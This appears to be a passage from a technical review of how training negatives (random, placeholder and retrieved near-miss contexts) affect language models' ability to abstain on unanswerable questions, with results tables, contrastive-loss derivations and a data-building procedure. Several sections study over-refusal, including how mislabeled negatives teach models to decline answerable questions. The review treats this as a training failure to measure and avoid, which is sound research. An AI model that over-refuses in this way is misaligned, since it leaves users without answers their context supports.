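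The near-perfect results after adding SQuAD 2.0 are harder to interpret than the earlier failures. The test contained only unanswerable cases, so a model that had become generally reluctant to answer could also have scored 99.9 percent, and the paper gives no over-refusal rate to rule this out. ChatGPT's passages were also short and vague, so a model could have done well by abstaining on vague text. These problems don't explain the earlier 1.1 percent, because a vague passage that names nobody should not lead a model to answer.

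T5 is also an old model, and its input contained only the question and the passage, whereas a current model would usually also get an instruction to abstain.

Two studies also disagree about the random passages themselves, and the disagreement is unresolved. Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter T5 on their answerable, random and empty examples, and it abstained on only 27.7 percent of random passages. A version that also gave a second answer from memory reached 35.6 percent. Both versions exceeded 99 percent only after the researchers added passages with the true answer replaced by a false one. Abdumalikov and colleagues reached 98 percent without those altered passages and report that adding them made no difference.

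Neither paper explains the gap. Model size can't be the whole reason, since the two-answer version of T5-Large reached only 63.8 percent in the earlier work. The gap may have arisen partly because Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues chose a training checkpoint by its accuracy on answerable questions, which could favor a model that seldom abstains. A model can train on tens of thousands of random passages and still fail to abstain on most new ones. When the two-answer model failed, it gave the same answer from the passage as from memory, so it apparently hadn't even learned to check whether the passage was about the question's topic.

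Fu, Godbole and Jia (2023), in *SCENE*, provide a check that doesn't rely on passages written by ChatGPT. They trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on the answerable questions of SQuAD 1.1 and various automatically produced negatives. They then tested it on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions written by people, and averaged the results of three training runs. In the table, "retrieved" negatives use the passage with the highest BM25 score among those that did not contain the answer's wording. BM25 is another measure of shared words that search engines commonly use. "Edited" negatives came from changing words in the question.

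| Negatives in training | Abstention on unanswerable questions | F1 on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 91.5 |
| Random | 3.4% | 91.3 |
| Random and edited | 40.8% | 86.5 |
| Retrieved | 43.1% | 85.5 |
| Retrieved and edited | 62.2% | 81.4 |
| Human-written (SQuAD 2.0) | 81.8% | 84.6 |

Training on random negatives barely changed the model's performance, as it did for T5 on related passages. Since the test questions were human-written and the model was different, ChatGPT's style can't be the main cause of the failure.

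The last column shows F1 on answerable questions, which Abdumalikov and colleagues did not measure. Retrieved negatives raised abstention by about 40 points over random ones and lowered this F1 by about six. But F1 doesn't always fall as abstention rises. Human-written negatives produced far more abstention than the retrieved and edited ones, and the model also answered better. Part of their advantage may be that the training and test questions came from the same crowdsourcing project.

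Fu and colleagues also tested the model trained without negatives by having it abstain whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Even with the threshold that worked best on the test questions, F1 on answerable questions fell to 40.2, while abstention on unanswerable ones reached 68.8 percent. A model that has never trained on negatives therefore can't get the same result just by abstaining when its confidence is low.

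### Transfer between kinds of insufficient evidence

The most detailed set of transfer experiments comes from fact-checking, where a model reads a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is not enough to tell. The last label corresponds to an insufficient context. Qiu and colleagues worked mainly with SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims and research abstracts, and made five kinds of insufficient evidence:

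- **Placeholder:** a fixed marker meaning that there is no evidence.
- **Random:** evidence that belongs to an unrelated claim.
- **Position-biased:** sentences from predictable places in a document that do not settle the claim.
- **BM25 near-miss:** text that shares many words with the claim but does not settle it.
- **Cited near-miss:** text from a document cited for the claim, but without the sentences that settle it.

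They trained a separate copy of DeBERTa, a language model often used for classification, on each kind and tested every copy on all five. Each test set had the same 76 supported and 40 refuted claims, and only the evidence for the remaining 61 changed. No claim had versions in both training and testing. The table gives F1 for the "not enough information" label, averaged over three training runs. This F1, which is a different measure from the one for SQuAD, runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the insufficient cases and seldom applies the label to anything else.

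| Trained on | Placeholder test | Position-biased test | Random test | BM25 test | Cited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Position-biased | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.445 | 0.294 |
| BM25 near-miss | 0.725 | 0.652 | 0.676 | 0.675 | 0.561 |
| Cited near-miss | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.599 | 0.508 | 0.578 |

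A model trained on placeholders scored perfectly on placeholders and zero on random, BM25 and cited evidence. It had learned to detect missing text, so it failed even when the evidence was about an unrelated subject. Training on random evidence worked on all three easy kinds but much less well on near-misses. Training on near-misses gave lower but more consistent scores across all the kinds tested.

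Length probably explains the position-biased row. The paper's token counts imply that position-biased evidence averaged about 22 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the evidence that settled a claim averaged about 266, so a model could tell them apart by length alone. Random evidence averaged about 182 tokens and BM25 near-misses about 225, so length was a weaker cue for those two types, and a difference in topic is a more likely cue.

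Some near-misses might have contained enough evidence to settle the claim, so Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on 54 cases that people had checked and found related to the claim but insufficient. The figures below are recall for DeBERTa and two similar networks, which is the share of these cases that each model correctly called insufficient.

| Trained on | DeBERTa | RoBERTa | SciBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
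| BM25 near-miss | 0.691 | 0.703 | 0.838 |
| Cited near-miss | 0.679 | 0.638 | 0.875 |
| Random | 0.216 | 0.186 | 0.099 |
| Position-biased | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

With 54 cases, the 95 percent interval for DeBERTa is 0.593 to 0.790 after BM25 training and 0.123 to 0.321 after random training. The sample is large enough to separate these two but too small to rank BM25 against cited near-misses. The model trained on random evidence wrongly labeled 57 percent of the cases as supported, as one would expect if it treated evidence on the right subject as evidence for the claim.

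Recall alone overstates how well the near-miss models perform, because a model can raise it by labeling more examples of every kind insufficient. On the cited test set, F1 for the supported and refuted labels averaged 0.29 after cited near-miss training and 0.48 after random training. BM25 training lowered F1 much less. On the BM25 test set, F1 for those two labels averaged 0.46, against 0.49 for the model trained on random evidence. So training on cited near-misses made DeBERTa better at detecting insufficient evidence partly at the expense of recognizing sufficient evidence, much as retrieved negatives did for Fu and colleagues' model.

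In smaller experiments on two Wikipedia datasets, models trained on placeholders again failed to detect near-misses, but the results add little about training on random evidence. On HoVer, where a claim may depend on facts from several articles, Qiu and colleagues made near-misses by removing one required fact. A model trained on placeholders detected none of them, while one trained on near-misses scored 0.835. On FEVER, they used simple classifiers based on word frequencies. The classifier trained on placeholders again scored zero on BM25 near-misses. Training on random evidence reached 0.414, slightly better than the 0.373 from training on BM25 near-misses. Word frequencies are a poor basis for judging whether evidence is sufficient, so the classifier may have been unable to learn much from harder negatives.

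In one test of DeBERTa, contrary to the general pattern, the model trained on random evidence did best of the five. Qiu and colleagues assembled another 114 human-checked cases in which the insufficient evidence came from the same document as the evidence that settled the claim. The random-trained model recognized 94.7 percent of them as insufficient. They also gave each model the same claims with the evidence that settled them. The random-trained model labeled both versions correctly for 80.7 percent of the claims, compared with 53.5 percent after BM25 training and 74.3 percent after cited near-miss training.

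The insufficient passages in this test, though, were much shorter than the human-checked BM25 and cited near-misses, averaging 24 tokens against 217, and contained about 23 percent of the claim's words, against 48 percent. A model that judged topic by shared words could have rejected many of them as off topic. A classifier that used only surface features such as length and word overlap could tell them from the other near-misses 99.7 percent of the time.

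The result also did not appear in the other two networks. After training on random evidence, SciBERT got both versions right for 14.0 percent of the claims and RoBERTa for 7.9 percent. RoBERTa recognized nearly all the insufficient passages, but only because it labeled almost every passage insufficient. The DeBERTa result is still a reason not to assume that a model trained on random evidence will fail on every near-miss. Whether it fails probably depends on how closely the near-miss resembles evidence that would settle the claim.

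### Training on a mixture

Qiu and colleagues compared three mixtures of negatives: the three easy kinds, the two near-miss kinds, and all five. The table gives DeBERTa's F1 for insufficient evidence on three of the tests and its recall on the 54 human-checked cases.

| Mixture in training | Random test | BM25 test | Cited test | Recall on checked cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three easy kinds | 0.960 | 0.379 | 0.273 | 0.178 |
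| Two near-miss kinds | 0.694 | 0.662 | 0.652 | 0.770 |
| All five kinds | 0.901 | 0.802 | 0.803 | 0.915 |

Models trained on a mixture of several kinds of easy negatives did no better on near-misses than models trained on random evidence alone. This fits the shortcut explanation, since a model can learn separate rules for recognizing missing text, short text and unrelated text, all of which fail on a near-miss.

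Training on the mixture of all five kinds gave better results than training on the near-miss mixture, even when the models were tested on near-misses. The easy examples may have taught the model to apply the label consistently, or the larger mixture may simply have provided more training examples. Qiu and colleagues kept the number of examples fixed in an experiment with a newer model, and their results help to separate these explanations.

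### Fine-tuning a model that can already judge evidence

That experiment also bears on the objection that a pretrained model can already distinguish a relevant context from a sufficient one. Qiu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, before and after fine-tuning it on the task with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The fine-tuned versions differed only in the text of the insufficient evidence, which appeared in 294 of the 831 training examples. Their results are averages over five runs.

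| Version of Qwen | F1 on placeholders | F1 on near-misses | Recall on checked cases | F1 on refuted claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.847 | 0.793 | 0.963 | 0.532 |
| Trained on placeholders | 1.000 | 0.054 | 0.011 | 0.645 |
| Trained on near-misses | 0.920 | 0.834 | 0.900 | 0.784 |
| Trained on all five kinds | 0.955 | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.795 |

The untrained model was good at recognizing near-misses, although its recall of 0.963 is somewhat inflated because it called the evidence insufficient in 45.3 percent of all cases, when the true share was 34.5 percent. Even so, its F1 on near-misses was 0.793. Training on fewer than 300 empty placeholder examples reduced that to 0.054, and the collapse happened in all five runs.

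The result rules out the simplest version of the objection, that a model able to judge whether its context is sufficient will keep doing so no matter which negatives it is trained on. It is also consistent with the nine-to-one calculation in the previous section.

Qiu and colleagues did not fine-tune Qwen on random evidence alone, so the effect of training it on mismatched contexts is unknown. A placeholder is a much easier cue than a change of topic. Training on random evidence did less damage to DeBERTa than training on placeholders, and the same could be true of Qwen. However, the smaller networks were also pretrained on large amounts of text, and they still failed on most near-misses after training on random evidence. Fine-tuning Qwen on random evidence alone would take few resources and would be the most useful addition to this work.

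The fixed training size also helps with the puzzle about mixtures. In the version trained on all five kinds, BM25 and cited near-misses made up 110 of the 294 negatives, or $h\approx0.37$ in the two-feature model. Replacing most of the near-misses with easier negatives lowered F1 on near-misses only from 0.834 to 0.817 and raised F1 on placeholders from 0.920 to 0.955. Near-misses were therefore effective without making up most of the negatives. Since the easier negatives didn't improve F1 on near-misses, DeBERTa's large gain from the five-way mixture may well have come from having more data. The experiment doesn't show how few near-misses would be enough, because 0.37 is far above the few percent at which the two-feature model predicts trouble.

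Ordinary chat training can also weaken abstention, even without a misleading set of negatives. *AbstentionBench* tested Tülu 3, an openly documented family of language models, at successive stages of training. Abstention on questions with too little context fell sharply when the model trained on example conversations. The paper suggests this may be because those conversations contained few such questions. A model's ability to abstain may therefore already be weaker by the time abstention training starts.

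Joren and colleagues fine-tuned models with "I don't know" as the target for some examples. In one setting, they used that target only where the retrieved context was insufficient. Retrieved contexts are usually on topic, so most of these negatives were probably near-misses. The trained models often gave more correct answers than before, but they still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained. The study didn't include random negatives for comparison, so it shows only that training on near-misses isn't enough by itself to make models abstain reliably.

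In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the hidden states of unchanged language models. Classifiers trained with SQuAD 2.0's near-miss passages usually ranked new cases slightly better than those trained with the passages deleted, but some ways of fitting the classifier reversed the difference. The harm from empty negatives may therefore be much smaller when training can't change the model itself.

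### Models without abstention training

Even without training to abstain, models tend to find mismatched contexts easier than near-miss ones. In *Characterizing LLM Abstention Behavior in Science QA with Context Perturbations*, Wen, Howe and Wang (2024) gave six models questions from SQuAD 2.0 and three scientific datasets, and told them to reply "Unanswerable" when they were not sure. They tested SQuAD 2.0's unanswerable questions with the original near-miss passages and again with random ones, so the questions are the same in both conditions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model abstained.

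| Model | Answerable question, original passage | Unanswerable question, near-miss passage | Unanswerable question, random passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 44.7 | 82.0 | 99.2 |
| Vicuna 13B | 21.1 | 64.9 | 96.6 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 4.4 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 24.9 | 84.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.7 | 53.3 | 99.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.1 | 83.5 | 99.8 |

Every model abstained more on random passages than on near-misses, by 15 points for Flan-T5 and up to 59 for Mistral. The models weren't following the topic-match rule, since all abstained on some near-misses and several abstained on most. GPT-4o abstained on 83.5 percent of near-misses but only 5.1 percent of answerable questions, so it must have been using more than the topic. Llama 2 abstained on 82.0 percent of near-misses, but this is less impressive because it also declined nearly half of the answerable questions.

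A random passage prompted more abstention than no passage. GPT-4o abstained on 40.0 percent of the answerable SQuAD questions when given no context and on all of them when given a random passage. A model may answer from memory when the context field is empty but take an irrelevant passage as a sign that the expected evidence is missing. Random passages are therefore especially easy negatives for models like these.

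BioASQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about biomedicine, is an exception to this pattern. None of the six models ever abstained on it when given a random passage. They tended to answer "no" instead. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it told the models to answer only "Yes" or "No" to such questions. When the researchers removed that instruction, two of the models that had almost never abstained on yes-or-no questions did so much more often. But the prompt can't be the whole explanation, because random passages greatly increased abstention on PubmedQA, which also consists of yes-or-no questions.

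Training on mismatched contexts would help most of these models little on general questions, since they already abstain on nearly all random passages. DPO would still give these pairs the same initial weight as any others. Much of the training could therefore go toward strengthening a preference the model already had, while its errors on near-misses went uncorrected.

The six models are now old, but more recent work finds the same gap. In Franzone and colleagues' legal tests, models declined 95.0 percent of the time with random passages and 74.0 percent with passages retrieved by BM25. The offline question-answering system in *Signed but Steerable* (2026) declined 99 percent of questions on subjects outside its document collection but only 66 percent of unanswerable questions on subjects within it. Cutting each context to its three best sentences raised the 66 percent figure to 80 percent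 but also raised over-refusal from 13 to 43 percent.

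## Finding near-miss contexts by retrieval

A search system can supply many near-miss contexts. It ranks the passages in a collection by how well they match a question. Passages near the top are usually on the question's topic, and those that don't answer it are near-misses. Researchers have studied how to pick such passages mainly to train better search systems, which have to rank a passage with the answer above similar passages without it, called hard negatives in that field.

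### How contrastive learning weights negatives

Many search systems use an encoder, a neural network that turns text into a vector (a list of numbers), and rank passages by how similar their vectors are to the question's vector. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Contrastive learning trains the encoder by comparison. Each example has a question, a passage that answers it (the positive) and several passages that are supposed not to (the negatives). Training raises the question's similarity to the positive and lowers its similarity to the negatives. The usual loss, InfoNCE, comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). In the form with cosine similarity that appears in *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026), the loss for one question is

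$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{s_0/\tau}}{\sum_{i=0}^{K}e^{s_i/\tau}},$$

where $s_0$ is the question's similarity to the positive and $s_1,\dots,s_K$ are its similarities to the $K$ negatives. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the positive when it has to pick one of the $K+1$ passages. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number, and a lower value makes small differences in similarity count for more.

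Write $p_i$ for the probability that the model gives to passage $i$. Differentiating the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_i}=\frac{p_i}{\tau}\quad\text{for a negative},\qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_0}=-\frac{1-p_0}{\tau}\quad\text{for the positive.}$$

Each negative therefore affects the update in proportion to $p_i$. Suppose the positive has a similarity of 0.9, the three negatives have similarities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1, and the temperature is 0.1.

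| Passage | Similarity | $e^{s/\tau}$ | Probability $p_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9 | 8,103 | 0.730 |
| Hard negative | 0.8 | 2,981 | 0.269 |
| Easy negative | 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.0007 |
| Easy negative | 0.1 | 2.7 | 0.0002 |

The hard negative accounts for more than 99 percent of the push on the negatives. Without it, the total push would be about 200 times smaller, and replacing it would take about 400 negatives at a similarity of 0.2. This depends heavily on the temperature. At $\tau=1$, the three negatives would have weights of 0.32, 0.17 and 0.16. At low temperatures, InfoNCE behaves much like DPO, where pairs that the model already ranks correctly lose their weight.

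The loss also shows how the source of the negatives determines what an ideal model learns. The 2018 paper proves that the best possible score for a passage $x$ and a question $q$ is proportional to $p(x\mid q)/p(x)$. The numerator is the probability that $x$ is the positive for $q$, and the denominator is the probability of drawing $x$ as a negative. If $p(x\mid t)$ is the probability of drawing $x$ from passages on the question's topic $t$, the ratio splits into two factors:

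$$\frac{p(x\mid q)}{p(x)}=\frac{p(x\mid q)}{p(x\mid t)}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid t)}{p(x)}.$$

The first factor distinguishes the passage with the answer from others on the same topic, and the second measures topic match. A perfect model would learn both from random negatives, but random passages are rarely on topic, so they give a real model almost no training signal for the first factor. If all the negatives come from the same topic, the denominator becomes $p(x\mid t)$ and only the first factor remains.

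### Mining methods

One early method comes from face recognition. *FaceNet* (2015) trains on triplets, each with an anchor photograph, another photograph of the same person and one of somebody else. The squared distance from the anchor to the other person's photograph must exceed the squared distance to the same person's photograph by a margin. If the margin is 0.2 and the squared distance to the same person's photograph is 0.4, a stranger's photograph at 1.5 already satisfies the condition and contributes nothing to training, while one at 0.5 leaves a loss of 0.1.

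FaceNet searches each batch for a "semi-hard" negative, which is slightly farther from the anchor than the positive is. According to *Deep Metric Learning via Facility Location* (2016), FaceNet uses the farthest negative if it finds no semi-hard one, and it needed batches of 1,800 images to find enough hard negatives. The rule normally skips negatives that are closer to the anchor than the positive is. In a text collection, those negatives would be the most likely to be unlabeled answers. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* (2020) also relied on semi-hard negatives and lists mining them within each batch as a major contributor to its improvement.

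For question answering, the simplest method is to take passages that share many words with the question. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) trained a pair of encoders to search 21 million Wikipedia passages. Most of its negatives were "in-batch", meaning the positives of other questions in the same batch, which takes almost no extra computation. The researchers then added one passage per question that had a high BM25 score but did not contain the answer's wording. The table shows how often the answer appeared in the first 5 or 20 search results.

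| Negatives per question | First 5 results | First 20 results |
|---|---|---|
| 7 random | 47.0% | 64.3% |
| 7 from BM25 | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| 127 in-batch | 55.8% | 73.0% |
| 127 in-batch, plus one BM25 passage for each question | 65.8% | 78.0% |

The last row also has about twice as many negatives as the one above it, because the added passages served as negatives for every question in the batch, but this can't explain most of the gain. In a smaller batch with 31 in-batch and 32 BM25 negatives, the figure for 20 results was 77.3 percent, well above the 73.0 percent from 127 in-batch negatives. Adding a second BM25 passage for each question lowered it to 76.4 percent. BM25 negatives alone did no better than random ones on this measure, so the benefit came from combining them with easier negatives.

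*Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) suggests that BM25 negatives help because they probably share the question's topic, which pushes the model to learn finer features. For even closer negatives, the paper's own phrase-search model uses other phrases from the passage that contains the answer.

BM25 negatives stay the same throughout training, so the model may learn to reject them and then gain little from seeing them again. Xiong, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval*, introduced a method called ANCE that keeps finding new ones:

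1. Train a first version of the encoder, for example with BM25 negatives.
2. Encode the whole collection with the current version and build a search index.
3. For each question, retrieve the 200 highest-ranked passages, drop the labeled positives and draw one of the rest as a negative.
4. Continue training while a second set of processors encodes the collection again, and replace the index every 10,000 batches.

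They argue that random negatives rarely include a hard one, because a batch is tiny compared with the collection and only a few passages are hard for any given question. If a question has 100 near-misses among 8.8 million passages, about one in 700 batches of 127 random negatives will contain one of them.

Some kinds of candidate are too numerous to index, such as the possible orderings of a long article's sentences. Jwalapuram, Joty and Lin (2021), in *Rethinking Self-Supervision Objectives for Generalizable Coherence Modeling*, trained a model to tell articles from shuffled versions. They sampled more shuffles than they needed, scored them with the current model, trained on the five it scored as most coherent, and repeated this as the model improved. The same procedure could select near-misses written by a language model.

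These hard negatives made training unstable when used directly, so Jwalapuram and colleagues added a large store of earlier negatives and a slowly changing copy of the encoder. The full method raised accuracy by 0.2 to 1.8 points on four independent tests compared with five randomly chosen shuffles. Those gains are smaller than or close to the variation between runs.

Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, focused on removing mislabeled negatives. They trained a cross-encoder, which processes the question and a passage together. It is more accurate than comparing two separate vectors, but too slow to run on millions of passages. They therefore retrieved candidates by comparing vectors, scored them with the cross-encoder, and kept as negatives only those that scored below 0.1.

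Both papers report mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO, a collection of web-search questions and 8.8 million passages. A question scores 1 if its highest-ranked relevant passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on down to tenth place. The table shows the average scores multiplied by 100.

| Negatives | Xiong and colleagues | Qu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| In-batch | 26.1 | 32.4 |
| BM25 | 29.9 | not tested |
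| BM25 and random | 31.1 | not tested |
| Dense retriever's top results, unfiltered | 33.0 | 26.0 |
| Dense retriever's top results, filtered | not tested | 36.4 |

Unfiltered hard negatives helped in one study and badly hurt performance in the other. The two columns aren't directly comparable because the models and training settings differ, but two differences may explain the opposite effects. Xiong and colleagues drew one negative per question from the top 200, whereas Qu and colleagues used four for each positive, which probably exposed their model to more mislabeled passages. Qu and colleagues' first retriever was also stronger than a BM25-trained one and may have placed more unlabeled answers near the top. Filtering raised their score by about ten points.

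Another filter takes less compute because it uses only the similarity scores. *NV-Embed* (2024), a text encoder, follows a rule from an earlier system called NV-Retriever, which discards any candidate that scores above 95 percent of the positive's score. If the positive scores 0.80, the cutoff is 0.76. Because the cutoff is relative, it adapts to questions whose scores are all high or all low. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) uses the same rule for searching images of document pages, to reduce false negatives.

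For abstention data, this rule can't reliably separate near-misses from false negatives, because similarity is closer to relevance than to sufficiency. The Harlow passage about the road opening and the designer of the rail deck might score 0.78 and be discarded, although it is the kind of context a builder wants. A long history of the county's railways that mentions the 1934 opening once might score 0.60 and stay.

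### Whether harder negatives remove shortcuts

All the gains measured above are in search. A model could rank passages better and still rely on a shortcut, perhaps a different one from before. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, using images that varied in color, shape and texture, with ten possible values for each. They made training harder by lowering the temperature or by sampling harder negatives.

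The encoders trained with easy negatives represented color well but shape and texture badly. Hard negatives improved shape and texture but made color worse. A lower InfoNCE loss also did not guarantee a better encoder, since across 33 encoders, those with lower loss made fewer errors predicting color but more predicting shape and texture.

Robinson and colleagues explain this with two proofs, both for idealized features that are uniformly distributed and independent. The first shows that an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether it separates the values of a particular feature or ignores that feature. The second shows that when positives and negatives all share a feature, any encoder that minimizes the loss ignores that feature, because it can't help tell them apart. Very hard negatives come close to this situation, because they match the positive in whatever features the encoder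 currently uses.

In abstention data, the shared feature would be topic. If every negative is a near-miss, the training data has no examples of an off-topic context being insufficient. This is consistent with Qiu and colleagues' finding that models trained only on near-misses did worse on random evidence than models trained on it. The proof probably overstates the danger for abstention, because topic and sufficiency are not independent, but it is another reason to keep some mismatched contexts in the data.

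Robinson and colleagues also propose a change to the loss that avoids the exchange. Their method, implicit feature modification, lowers the positive's similarity by a small amount $\varepsilon$, raises each negative's by the same amount, and averages the resulting loss with the ordinary one. In the worked example, $\varepsilon=0.1$ lowers the positive's similarity from 0.9 to 0.8 and raises the hard negative's from 0.8 to 0.9. The hard negative's weight is then 0.73 in the modified loss, compared with 0.27 in the ordinary one. On the test images, the method improved the representation of all three features at every temperature they tried. On a standard set of photographs, it raised accuracy by at most 0.7 points. They tested it only on images, so its effect on abstention is unknown. It also can't replace near-misses, because changing similarity scores doesn't supply on-topic contexts that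 lack the answer.

### How often a mined negative is false

Collections rarely have complete labels. In MS MARCO, annotators marked an average of 1.1 passages per question as positive, out of 8.8 million, and mining methods treat the rest as negatives. Qu and colleagues examined the top-ranked unlabeled passages for 100 questions and found that about 70 percent were positives or highly relevant. A highly relevant passage may not contain the answer, so the share that did may be lower.

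One of their examples shows how a passage can support the answer without being labeled. The question is how many kilohertz are in a megahertz, and the labeled passage gives the number as 1,000. The second-ranked passage, which is unlabeled, defines "kilo" as a thousand and "mega" as a million, and converts 0.005 megahertz to 5 kilohertz. After filtering, the negative for this question was the fourteenth-ranked passage, which describes measuring processor speed in megahertz and gigahertz. That passage is a near-miss, but an easier one than a passage full of unit conversions would be.

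Filtering lowers the error rate but does not bring it to zero. Qu and colleagues checked a sample of the passages that the cross-encoder had labeled with confidence, both positive and negative, and found more than 90 percent of the labels correct. The error rate was similar in the human audit of fact-checking near-misses by Qiu and colleagues, which breaks down as follows:

| Result of the audit | Candidates | Share of the 250 |
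|---|---|---|
| Evidence supported the claim | 14 | 5.6% |
| Evidence refuted the claim | 13 | 5.2% |
| Insufficient, but off topic or otherwise not hard | 28 | 11.2% |
| Insufficient and hard | 195 | 78.0% |

The first two rows total 10.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 7.2 to 14.8 percent. A builder with a similar pipeline would need to mine nearly 130 candidates to get 100 usable near-misses.

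Two people judged each candidate independently, without seeing the existing label, any model's prediction or how the passage had been found. They agreed on whether it was a valid negative in 94.8 percent of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.74. They agreed on the kind of insufficiency in only 54.9 percent of cases. People can therefore check the label fairly reliably, but they would classify near-misses by kind much less reliably.

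The short same-document passages in the previous section came from a set of 122 candidates. A separate audit found only 3.3 percent of those candidates invalid. The lower rate may come from the length of the passages rather than their source, because a single sentence has less room for an unnoticed answer than a whole abstract.

### Why false negatives teach over-refusal

A false negative in search training pushes one good passage down the ranking, but in abstention training it explicitly teaches the model to over-refuse, because it marks abstention as the better response to a context that supports an answer.

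The loss can't distinguish such a pair from a true near-miss. Suppose a training set has 500 answerable pairs and 500 negatives, and half of the negatives are labeled as near-misses. At the audit's error rate, 27 of those 250 have sufficient contexts. If the model judges sufficiency perfectly and favors the right response with a DPO margin of 5 on every pair, each answerable pair has a weight of 0.0067, for a total of 3.3. Each of the 27 mislabeled pairs has a margin of $-5$ and a weight of 0.993, for a total of 26.8. The mislabeled pairs therefore have about eight times the total weight of the answerable pairs, and they train the model towards abstention.

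If the model can't distinguish correctly labeled sufficient contexts from those mislabeled as near-misses, its best estimate of the probability that a sufficient context is insufficient is 27 in 527, or about 5 percent. It would still favor answering. If all the negatives were near-misses and 70 percent of them were mislabeled, the estimate would be 41 percent, and a small further bias towards abstention could make the model abstain in many cases.

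But the model often can tell the groups apart, which makes the damage more specific. Labeled positives tend to state the answer directly, while false negatives are more likely to support it indirectly, as the kilohertz passage does. A model could fit both by learning to answer only when the context states the answer directly. It would then do well on ordinary answerable questions but over-refuse when the answer requires combining facts or doing a little arithmetic. A test of over-refusal that used only direct statements would not detect this.

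### Which retrievers give confusable contexts

A retriever is useful for this purpose if its results lead models to answer without support. Franzone and colleagues compared five sources of context for 100 questions on criminal law. They removed the supporting passage and the rest of its numbered part of the manual, then filled the context with ten other passages. Four models with 14 to 744 billion parameters answered each question, giving 400 responses per source. In a second condition, they kept the supporting passage and added nine distractors from the same kind of source. The last column shows how often the models then gave an answer that was correct, complete and fully supported. With the supporting passage alone, they did so 67.2 percent of the time.

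| Source of the other passages | Correct refusals without the supporting passage | Ideal answers with it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.0% | 64.0% |
| GloVe | 90.0% | 54.5% |
| Contriever | 76.8% | 57.5% |
| BM25 | 74.0% | 61.8% |
| Nomic | 73.8% | 57.5% |

GloVe is an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, while Contriever and Nomic are neural text encoders. In the refusal column, random and GloVe contexts are clearly separated from the Contriever, BM25 and Nomic contexts, but the differences among those three are too small to rank them with 400 responses each. BM25 did as well as the neural retrievers even though the benchmark's writers deliberately worded the questions differently from the supporting passages. BM25 is a reasonable starting point for a builder with little computing power.

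False negatives could explain part of the gap. The refusal figures count every context without the supporting passage and its topic family as insufficient. If BM25 found the answer elsewhere in the manual, a correct answer would have counted as a failure to abstain. If this happened in 10.8 percent of BM25 contexts, as in Qiu and colleagues' audit, and the models answered every time, they would have failed to abstain on about 17 percent of the truly insufficient contexts. That is still more than three times the 5 percent for random contexts.

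The order also differs between the two columns. GloVe passages did the most harm when the supporting passage was present, but refusing was easy when it was absent. Evidently, a context that distracts a model from an answer doesn't necessarily lead it to invent one.

In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) gave three models one passage containing the answer and a growing number of passages without it. Accuracy fell further when the added passages came from a stronger retriever, and Gemini 1.5 Pro performed well with random passages but not with retrieved ones. Every context was sufficient to answer the question, so the experiment measured distraction rather than abstention, which limits what builders can take from it. The paper's criticism that many common long-context tests use random passages as filler, and so miss the errors that retrieved passages cause, still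 applies to abstention. Jin and colleagues recommend testing with hard negatives from the retriever that the system will use, and the same reasoning supports using that retriever to build training data.

### Steps for building abstention data

These results suggest the following procedure, starting from questions with known answers and supporting passages. No study has tested the whole sequence on abstention.

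1. Retrieve candidates for each question with the system's own retriever and with BM25. Take them from a range of ranks, since the very top results are the likeliest to contain the answer.
2. Remove the supporting passage and its relatives, such as duplicates, overlapping excerpts and neighboring sections.
3. Assemble the context exactly as the model will see it, and have a strong model judge whether the whole of it supports an answer. Passages that are insufficient separately may be sufficient together.
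4. Keep only the contexts that the judge confidently calls insufficient, and discard the doubtful ones.
5. Have two people independently check a random sample of what remains, without telling them how the passages were chosen. If they find too many false negatives, tighten the filter and draw a new sample.

Searching for the answer's wording is a poor substitute for the third step. Qu and colleagues point out that it works best for short factual answers, but even there it makes mistakes in both directions. "Trains crossed the Harlow bridge three years after it opened to cars in 1931" supports the answer without containing "1934". "The Harlow bridge was repainted in 1934" contains the date but no information about trains. A filter on wording would keep the first as a negative and discard the second, which is a valuable near-miss because models tend to answer with any suitable date.

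The size of the human sample depends on how many errors a builder can accept. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 5 percent of the contexts are false negatives, the checkers need to examine about 60 and find no false negatives. If they examine 250 and find an error rate near 10 percent, the margin of error is about four percentage points.

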